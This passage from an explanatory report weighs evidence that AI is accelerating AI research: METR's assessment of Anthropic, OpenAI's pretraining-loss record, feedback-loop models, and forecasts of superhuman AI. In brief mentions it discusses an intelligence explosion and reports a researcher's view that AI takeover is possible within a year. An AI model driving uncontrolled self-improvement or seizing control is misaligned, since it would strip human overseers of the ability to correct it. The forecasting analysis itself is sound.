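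This would also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes every developer. The comparison period starts in March 2024, so the industry-wide trend already includes most of OpenAI's acceleration, while Anthropic's own earlier trend does not. An industry trend can accelerate just because a faster-growing company replaces the leader. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes this happening with revenue. AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026, as Anthropic, growing tenfold a year, came to outweigh OpenAI, growing three- to fourfold.

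The late-arrival theory explains the start of Anthropic's acceleration well, and it is consistent with METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. It explains the pace in October 2026 less well, because METR saw internal figures on reinforcement learning and still thought AI was responsible for most of the current speed-up. Reasoning training could also have come first and produced better agents, which then sustained the pace. Later progress could help distinguish the two causes. If the cause is reasoning training that arrived late, Anthropic's progress should follow a steeper but straight line, whereas growing help from AI could keep bending the line upwards.

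Neither cause necessarily improves every ability. Epoch AI found no acceleration in 2024 on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that companies hadn't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at that kind of task. An average such as ECI can therefore rise faster while some skills improve at the same rate as before.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

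On 22 November, OpenAI released a different kind of evidence, pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the negative logarithm of that probability is its score for the word. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these scores over many words or pieces of words. A loss of 0.7 means that the model is, on average, about as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options.

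OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that better prediction is the main source of modern AI's abilities and that developers should adopt it as a common measure. The published record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all scored on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of training.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity, which expresses a model's uncertainty as a number of equally likely options, fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second. Other ways of fitting the trend give an acceleration of between four and ten times.

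The ratio is large in large part because the earlier rate of progress was close to zero. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the record shows almost no difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are nearly three years apart. If OpenAI spent 2026 catching up after an unusually slow period, its average rate over all the years is a fairer baseline, and the recent rate is only three to four times that average.

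There is good reason to think OpenAI was catching up. The pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it finished a base model known as Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Ordinary human research and postponed growth in computing power could therefore explain the break, and gw thinks any theory about AI assistance should have to explain it better than this one does. Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change is less clear. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR thinks this is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

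Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. It would help test Lambert's best argument, which is that scaling laws make each step of progress require exponentially more compute. If OpenAI achieved the recent fall by using vastly more training compute, the result doesn't weaken Lambert's argument. But if the fall came mostly from better algorithms, OpenAI has at least temporarily found a way around the problem. The published record doesn't contain enough information to tell which happened.

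The measurement may have flaws. OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small, and Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens, the pieces that a model predicts, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort the measurement. If a passage contains 100 units of surprise for two equally good models, the one that splits it into 100 tokens has a loss of 1.0 per token, while the one that splits it into 125 has a loss of 0.8. Davidmanheim (2026) warns in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that comparing OpenAI with Anthropic has the same problem because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word.

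### Loss and capability disagree

Models can improve substantially even when pretraining loss barely changes. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives GPT-4o a capability score of 127 and o3 a score of 149. Most of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss misses much of what makes models capable, because large-scale reinforcement learning raised capability a lot while barely changing loss. He still calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, and he published Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan also objects to Pachocki's proposal to use loss as a limit on development. He argues that companies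 would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

In 2026 the disagreement reversed. OpenAI's loss began falling much faster, but neither ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break in trend at that time. On 5 December, three METR researchers proposed an explanation, summarised by Techkoll. Benchmark scores depend both on how well a model predicts the next token and on how well it uses a long series of tokens to work through a problem. If OpenAI's gains came mainly from longer reasoning until 2025 and mainly from pretraining in 2026, capability scores could rise steadily throughout.

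This is still a hypothesis, which METR published in an unfinished note. If it is correct, the sevenfold figure reflects a change in where OpenAI's progress comes from more than a change in its overall speed. The figure would then add little to the evidence from Anthropic that AI is accelerating progress, but it would still be evidence against the idea that pretraining had run out of improvements.

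### How much faster must the researchers be?

AI can directly speed up research, but it can't directly increase Anthropic's supply of chips. A doubled rate of progress therefore implies that the work AI does affect has more than doubled in speed. Cotra calculates this speed-up in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra took no part in METR's assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence.

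Suppose that better algorithms and more training compute each supplied half of the old rate of progress. If the total rate has doubled and compute still contributes the same amount, algorithms must now contribute 1.5 times the old total, up from 0.5, so they are improving three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two have equal weight and an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 1, labour has to rise ninefold, the square of the speed-up. The next table applies the same reasoning to other rates.

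| Overall progress, compared with the old rate | Required speed-up in algorithms | Required speed-up in labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 5.8 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

Cotra's range is four to nine times, because she allows for a smaller speed-up in algorithms. She then raises the estimate to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and labour has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. She imagines each researcher working ten times as fast, which would help far more than having ten times as many researchers.

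In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's employees said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra finds it striking that this is close to the calculated figure of around ten. But METR considers the polls very loose evidence, and the calculation is sensitive to its inputs. METR would not have been surprised by rates from 1.3 to three times, which correspond to between 2.6 and 25 times the labour. A figure near ten is plausible, but it may match the polls by chance.

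### Three stages of the loop

AI could make researchers ten times faster without creating a feedback loop that accelerates. Tom Davidson, whose models of automated research appeared earlier, treats these as separate questions in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026). After seeing the METR evidence, he believes full automation of AI research is much closer than he had thought, because AI is better at research and improving faster than he had realised. The evidence only moderately increased his expectation that an intelligence explosion would follow.

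Davidson divides the loop into three stages. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. The loop's strength depends on all three, so a weak stage can cancel out a strong one.

Davidson changed his mind most about the step from capability to labour, and the evidence is strongest there. A moderate rise in ECI seems to have brought a large rise in useful labour. Anthropic's staff put their productivity gain at about fourfold in March and twelvefold in October. People tend to overestimate such gains, and the question was asked differently in each poll, but error could explain the whole increase only if it had grown a great deal in seven months.

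How much labour adds to total effort depends on whether experiments hold research back. Davidson argues that a doubling of speed without faster growth in compute rules out the strongest bottleneck views, under which extra labour makes almost no difference. The table above supports this if METR's central estimate is about right. With equal weights and a σ of 0.5, even unlimited labour can only double research output, but a rate of 1.7 requires algorithms to improve 2.4 times as fast. At the bottom of METR's range, algorithms need to improve only 1.6 times as fast, which four times the labour can achieve with a σ of 0.5, so a fairly severe shortage of experiments remains possible.

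Davidson never thought the strongest bottleneck views were the most plausible. A shortage of compute could still appear later, when AI produces far more ideas than the company can test. Progress may also depend on algorithms that help only in larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues' work suggests, and the METR data come from a period when training runs were still growing. Davidson therefore changes his view of this stage only slightly, which seems right.

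He changes his view least about the step from effort to capability. Some of the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning, which let a given amount of research produce more progress. Progress did get faster, so anyone who doubts that AI contributed much must attribute more of the speed-up to this step. But another technique this helpful may not follow. If nostalgebraist is right about the late arrival of reasoning training, each company gets this gain only once, and it is weak evidence about how hard the next discovery will be.

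### What would happen with a fixed stock of chips

A software-driven explosion requires the feedback loop to accelerate without more chips, but Anthropic has been adding chips throughout. On Cotra's assumptions, the doubled rate of progress is made up of 0.5 times the old rate from training compute and 1.5 times from algorithms. If Anthropic stopped adding computing power, the contribution from compute would disappear at once, and progress would continue at 1.5 times the old rate, at least at first. The rate could then rise or fall.

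The result would depend on r, the returns to research. On the same assumptions about labour and experiments, progress accelerates only if r is above 2, and the published estimate for language models ranges from well below 2 to well above it. METR's finding doesn't narrow that range much, because a large increase in research labour would speed up progress for a while whether r is 1 or 3. The two cases would differ only later, once the easy ideas are gone.

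A sustained doubling is somewhat more informative than a brief one. If AI had given researchers a single boost in early 2026 and then stopped improving, progress should have drifted back towards the old rate as ideas got harder to find. Anthropic's unreleased models suggest that this hasn't happened, so AI's contribution has probably been growing. But compute and staff have been growing too, so a fairly weak feedback loop could keep the rate up for a year. Davidson thinks the evidence "could go either way". He adds that automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster even if it never accelerated further, and he considers that more than society can handle.

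It also matters which abilities are improving. METR's conclusion covers well-specified tasks, and METR says the connection to broader real-world ability is uncertain. Anthropic's benchmarks are becoming too easy, which makes differences between its best models harder to measure. AECI could look much the same even if research judgment had improved at the old rate or not at all.

In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, Linch (2026) points out that today's AI can solve famous problems in mathematics but can't yet run a medium-sized internet business, and that it still speeds up AI research enormously. Linch infers that AI research is more like mathematics than entrepreneurship, so AI can do most of it without being good at everything. This is a fair point against anyone who expects an AI with uneven abilities to be of little use in building its successor.

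The Anthropic evidence is less effective against Lambert's argument, because he already expects AI to be very good at raising scores, and AECI is built from scores. It shows that AI with uneven abilities can help people raise scores about twice as fast. Testing whether research judgment also sped up would require a measure of it over the same two years. The figures needed to test the feedback loop with chips held fixed may already exist, since METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress before the company redacted them.

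## How forecasts change with the choice of model

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026, and within two weeks several forecasters had brought forward their dates for superhuman AI. Others accepted that Anthropic was moving faster but still did not expect an explosion. The two groups disagree less than it seems, because people use "AI timelines" for three different forecasts: when AI will fully automate AI research, how fast progress will be afterwards, and how far the gains will spread beyond well-specified tasks.

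Lambert's frictions matter most for how fast AI research moves after full automation and how widely AI's skills spread to other work. Duplicated work and scarce chips would slow research after full automation as well as before it, and skills learned on checkable tasks may not carry over to running a business or a hospital. The date of full automation depends more on how fast AI is already improving, and that trend already includes the effects of current friction. But full automation requires research judgment, so if AI's judgment stops improving, the date will be later too.

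Two people who agree on the date of full automation can still expect very different progress afterwards. In the earlier example, software has been doubling once a year and full automation suddenly makes research labour ten times as large, on a fixed stock of chips. If the returns to research (r) are 0.5, the burst of progress fades after a year. If r is 1.5, with λ = 1 and β = 2/3, software in the basic growth equation reaches infinity after about five months, so progress would accelerate until training times or some other limit stopped it. The years before automation could look much the same in both cases.

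Asking forecasters about speed is harder than asking about dates. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, defines a tripling of the pace of progress in terms of effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow that fast over some two-year period before 2029. Some of their explanations suggested that they had understood the question differently, despite the definition. Effective compute also rises when companies buy more chips, so a tripled pace wouldn't prove that software was improving itself.

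### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The best-known forecast of a fast takeoff is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published on 3 April 2025. In it, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note that November saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later. The scenario assumes that research judgment and broad ability arrive soon after excellent coding.

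The AI Futures Project now forecasts three milestones, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) define in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. With a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), the company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which would let it automate all white-collar work.

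Passing the SAR test is easier than achieving full automation. The test compares AI alone with people alone, so an AI with poor judgment could pass by producing far more of everything else. The company might still get better results by keeping some of its researchers.

In their update of 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that SAR would probably arrive during 2027, and they gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected SAR soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to reach the dates in the update.

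| Method | Forecast for SAR | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 | Research judgment improves in step with overall progress |
| Extend employees' estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 | The estimates are accurate and grow exponentially |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for levels of automation | Late 2027 | The last tasks are no harder to automate than the earlier ones |
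| Extend the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 | Each further point on the index helps research more than the last |
| Use Davidson's simple model of an explosion | Some time in 2027 | Software alone can sustain an explosion |
| Keep only the simulation runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | The simulation's equations are right |

The first three methods leave out any further speed-up from automation but still give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Forecasting SAR in 2027 therefore doesn't require a self-amplifying loop. Someone who accepts Lambert's view of linear progress could arrive at the same date, provided that progress continues at its recent pace and judgment improves along with it.

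That condition about judgment is the weakest part of the forecast. The group uses "research taste" to mean roughly what Lambert says AI lacks. In the median filtered run, AI had the taste of a median researcher by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's November test, in which staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although a median researcher's designs might also have failed.

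The February date also rests on a few unusual simulation runs. The group's simulation draws its inputs at random, and Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times by November 2026. Runs that far from the centre tend to have extreme inputs, which produce extreme results later. If few runs reached this speed-up because the simulation's equations are wrong, selecting those runs won't correct the error. Lifland and colleagues looked for such errors but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the forecast dates moved later. The February date therefore deserves much less weight than the simple extrapolations.

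### Other forecasts that extend the trend

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, extrapolated from Anthropic's automation figures in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. He projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and will plausibly be close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

His dates depend on the shape of the curve. Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and about 26% in August. Taking the February figure as 1%, a straight line through the two points passes 50% in February 2027 and 90% in December 2027. An S-shaped curve through the same points passes 50% in October 2026 and 90% around the start of February 2027. Both curves assume that the remaining tasks will be as easy for Claude to take over as the early ones were, which people who believe in bottlenecks deny. The share that Claude leads also doesn't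 measure how much work needs no supervision, which was still zero in August.

Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported on 19 November that Sentinel, a forecasting group, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. The reason given for the shorter forecasts is that AI is speeding up research and may create a runaway loop. Forecasting superhuman AI in general also means assuming that the gains will spread well beyond research.

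Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Barring a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He thinks some people overreacted to METR's report by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. But he expects an AI that can take over AI research to build broader superintelligence quickly, so his dates for the two are close together. He also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months, and that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

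### Does automated research lead to everything else?

Karthik Tadepalli, the economist who modelled capability and efficiency separately, endorsed METR's findings in an explainer but later grew uncomfortable with that position. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that people with long timelines usually dispute the step from SAR to TED-AI, and that METR's report contains no evidence about that step. An AI doing AI research can test a training method on its own company's chips, but to become a better surgeon or negotiator, it may need data from operations and negotiations, which accumulates only as fast as they take place. He finds such a bottleneck plausible but says he hasn't studied it enough to argue for it.

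This is a good objection to a high probability of TED-AI in 2027, but it doesn't affect the forecast for SAR. It also isn't an argument for a low probability of TED-AI, because METR's evidence doesn't show whether the gains will spread.

Tadepalli also doubts that AI labour caused most of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in compute used for experiments. He thinks Anthropic almost certainly gave its researchers more chips, since a company has good reason to do so when its researchers become more productive. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

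He also considers what the reported gains would mean in practice. In Greenblatt's model, if AI makes every researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, than give up frontier AI. The 98% figure fits a rule that speeding up every researcher by some factor has the same value as multiplying the staff by the square of that factor (7² = 49, and a company with one forty-ninth of its staff has lost 98%). OpenAI's researchers said they would give up 40% of headcount or 30% of computing power. By the same rule, losing 40% of headcount corresponds to a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. Tadepalli calculates that this would make overall progress 1.10–1.12 times as fast, and guesses that the true effect is somewhat larger.

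Respondents to the OpenAI question compared frontier AI with GPT-5.2, an older but still capable model, rather than with no AI, so their answers understate AI's total contribution. The answers also concern OpenAI, while METR studied Anthropic. Multiplying 1.24 by 1.12 gives 1.39, which is less than a doubling and far below METR's central estimate, although METR wouldn't have found it surprising. If Tadepalli is right about both causes, either Anthropic's progress sped up less than METR thinks or something else, such as hiring, caused much of the speedup.

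Google DeepMind's progress gives him another argument. Many people, including Tadepalli, had stopped counting it as a leading company because they expected better internal models to keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead. Its Gemini 4 models then closed much of the gap between the companies' public models, although its figures on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If the feedback loop strongly favoured the leader, closing that gap should have been harder. However, catching up is easier than leading, and nobody outside the companies knows how far apart their unreleased models are.

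### Fast progress without an explosion

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it describes as a system that works under human supervision. The company expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks, and it thinks computing power may matter more as other limits ease. It also says that rapid recursive self-improvement is not necessarily something to pursue. Lambert could accept nearly all of this. The goal assumes that agents will steadily get better at research, but it does not include a prediction of how fast progress will be afterwards.

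OpenAI said in September that it had met its previous goal of building a research intern, but in October its agents still couldn't finish most four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. A system can evidently meet OpenAI's definition while needing a lot of help, and the same may be true of the automated researcher in 2028.

Lambert forecasts the longest period without an explosion. In March he wrote in Interconnects that lossy self-improvement would last "for a few years" and would not be enough for a fast takeoff. He gives no probability for this. The forecast depends on friction growing at least as fast as AI's contribution to research, and each step of progress still needing far more resources than the last.

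Naam also expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, but no sudden explosion "anytime soon". He judges the loop five to ten times too weak to sustain itself, and assumes it won't become several times stronger as automation proceeds. Lambert mostly blames organisation and the breadth of research, whereas Naam relies on falling returns, so evidence that AI had acquired good research judgment would weaken Lambert's case more than Naam's.

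Davidson expects automation soon but has real doubts about an explosion, and is less confident of one than the AI Futures Project is. His position stays closer to the evidence than the others do, because METR's report supports early automation much better than it supports an explosion.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Most forecasters underestimated AI progress over the past 18 months. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with events, using the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which he belongs to, and other sources. The general public was furthest off, along with superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions. AI experts came closer but still underestimated progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, though reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have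 worked quite well. Naam cites the institute's own review of forecast accuracy as evidence of the same tendency to underestimate AI, and says he could be the next to do so.

The largest errors were in mathematics and programming. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

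Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. The panel predicted that AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. A jagged frontier would produce this pattern, since the surprises were greatest where programs can check the answers. AI companies' revenue fits the pattern less well, because it was also higher than expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and they had passed $100 billion by July. People who pay for AI presumably find it useful for something other than benchmarks, though much of that money may come from programming.

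Epoch AI found that forecasters underestimated 2025 scores on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, but overestimated them on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, where the median forecast was 88% and the result was 81%. Some respondents had expected AI companies to avoid reporting high Cybench scores for fear of scrutiny. Forecasting a benchmark score partly involves predicting what companies will choose to work on and publish.

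*AI 2027* has done well for such an aggressive scenario. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised this to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Applying 75% to the same calendar gives August 2027 to the end of 2028. They expected growth in training compute and staff to slow, which would delay the takeoff further unless AI research made up the difference.

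METR's report complicates this grade. Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario in November, even though most measured quantities had been behind it. A given level of AI may help research more than it does in the scenario, or the 1.7 estimate may be too high.

The group's forecasts have moved back and forth. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. According to a reader's comment on the project's blog, in August he lowered his chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027 from 25% to 23%. In November the group's range began at 35%. Responding to new evidence is reasonable, but a forecast that changes this much in three months could easily change again.

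Greenblatt's record is mixed. According to Mowshowitz, he expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. The AI Futures Project reads METR's central estimate as 1.7, and if that estimate is right, his forecast was much too low. But METR wouldn't have been surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that on a logarithmic scale, its contribution would be 1.23, which is within his range. His forecast would also be largely right if Tadepalli's figures are correct.

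Greenblatt's earlier forecast can't be settled until 2027 or 2028. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt judged that AI was unlikely to reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks by the start of 2028, and expected full automation before then to require a large, trend-breaking breakthrough. Todd thinks a horizon of about six hours at 80% success is on track for the end of 2026. If it then doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach a working month of 167 hours in mid-2028. Naam's conversion from ECI scores put the best model at 26.7 hours in September, which would lead to a working month by mid-2027. Greenblatt would therefore be right under Todd's estimate of AI's present ability but wrong under Naam's.

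Lambert's March essay was also partly right. He correctly expected at least a year of rapid progress, but he found another big step hard to imagine and was unsure what models would master in 2026 apart from code and operating a computer through text commands. Models went on to solve famous problems in mathematics. He was closer on agents, predicting that only a few people could make good use of 30 or 40 at once. By November, OpenAI's research agents averaged 5.7 eight-hour days of running time per researcher. The heaviest users spent roughly ten times as much as the median researcher, and Udinmwen puts their computing costs at up to $23,000 a day.

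His main prediction, that progress will look more linear than exponential, is hard to score. Epoch AI finds that the best public models gained a steady 14 ECI points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, which is a straight line, but on a logarithmic scale. Anthropic's own scores have bent upwards even on that scale, which counts against his prediction. However, he was describing how the curve would look after several years, and only nine months have passed.

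### Anthropic's threshold

These forecasting disputes affect practical decisions through company safety policies. Anthropic sets its threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress at a factor of two. After reading the policy and METR's report, Ajeya Cotra concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. When Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold, it relied partly on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

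If the test counts only acceleration that AI itself has caused, the answer depends on the choice of model. METR's evidence implies a speed-up of about 1.7 times, just short of the threshold of two, while Tadepalli's figures suggest a good deal less. Including expected acceleration avoids having to settle this after the fact, but it makes the threshold depend on a forecast. A company that accepted Lambert's view could expect the speed-up to level off before reaching two, and could wait.

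One advantage of a threshold based on speed is that it doesn't depend on whether an explosion will follow. If progress doubles in speed, a company has half as long to test each new level of capability, whether r is above or below 1.

### What each view predicts for 2027

Four measurements in 2027 would help distinguish between these views. The most important is the speed of research after removing the contribution of growing computing power. On Cotra's assumptions, that speed in October 2026 was about 1.5 times Anthropic's old total rate. The others are AI's success on judgment tasks, the gap between its time horizons on benchmarks and at work, and the share of research decisions that people still make.

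No forecaster has given numbers for all four, so most of the entries below are inferred from the assumptions behind each view. All the entries are conditional on companies not deliberately slowing down.

| Measure in 2027 | Explosion likely to begin (Lifland and colleagues) | Early automation, explosion uncertain (Davidson) | Lossy self-improvement (Lambert) | Rapid progress, weak loop (Naam) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
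| **Research speed with compute growth removed** | Climbs throughout the year, well past 1.5 times the old rate | Climbs as automation approaches, then either accelerates or levels off | Levels off as friction grows | Drifts down as ideas get harder to find |
| **Success on judgment tasks** | Reaches the level of the best AI researchers by the end of the year | Approaches that level in AI research, with other fields uncertain | Improves slowly and stays below good researchers | Improves, but remains unreliable on messy work |
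| **Gap between benchmark and workplace horizons** | Closes as agents complete whole research projects | Narrows in AI research and may stay wide elsewhere | Stays wide | Keeps growing |
| **Human share of research decisions** | Falls close to zero, apart from formal approval | Falls quickly | Stays high for research direction and the allocation of chips | Falls slowly, as people handle what agents get wrong |
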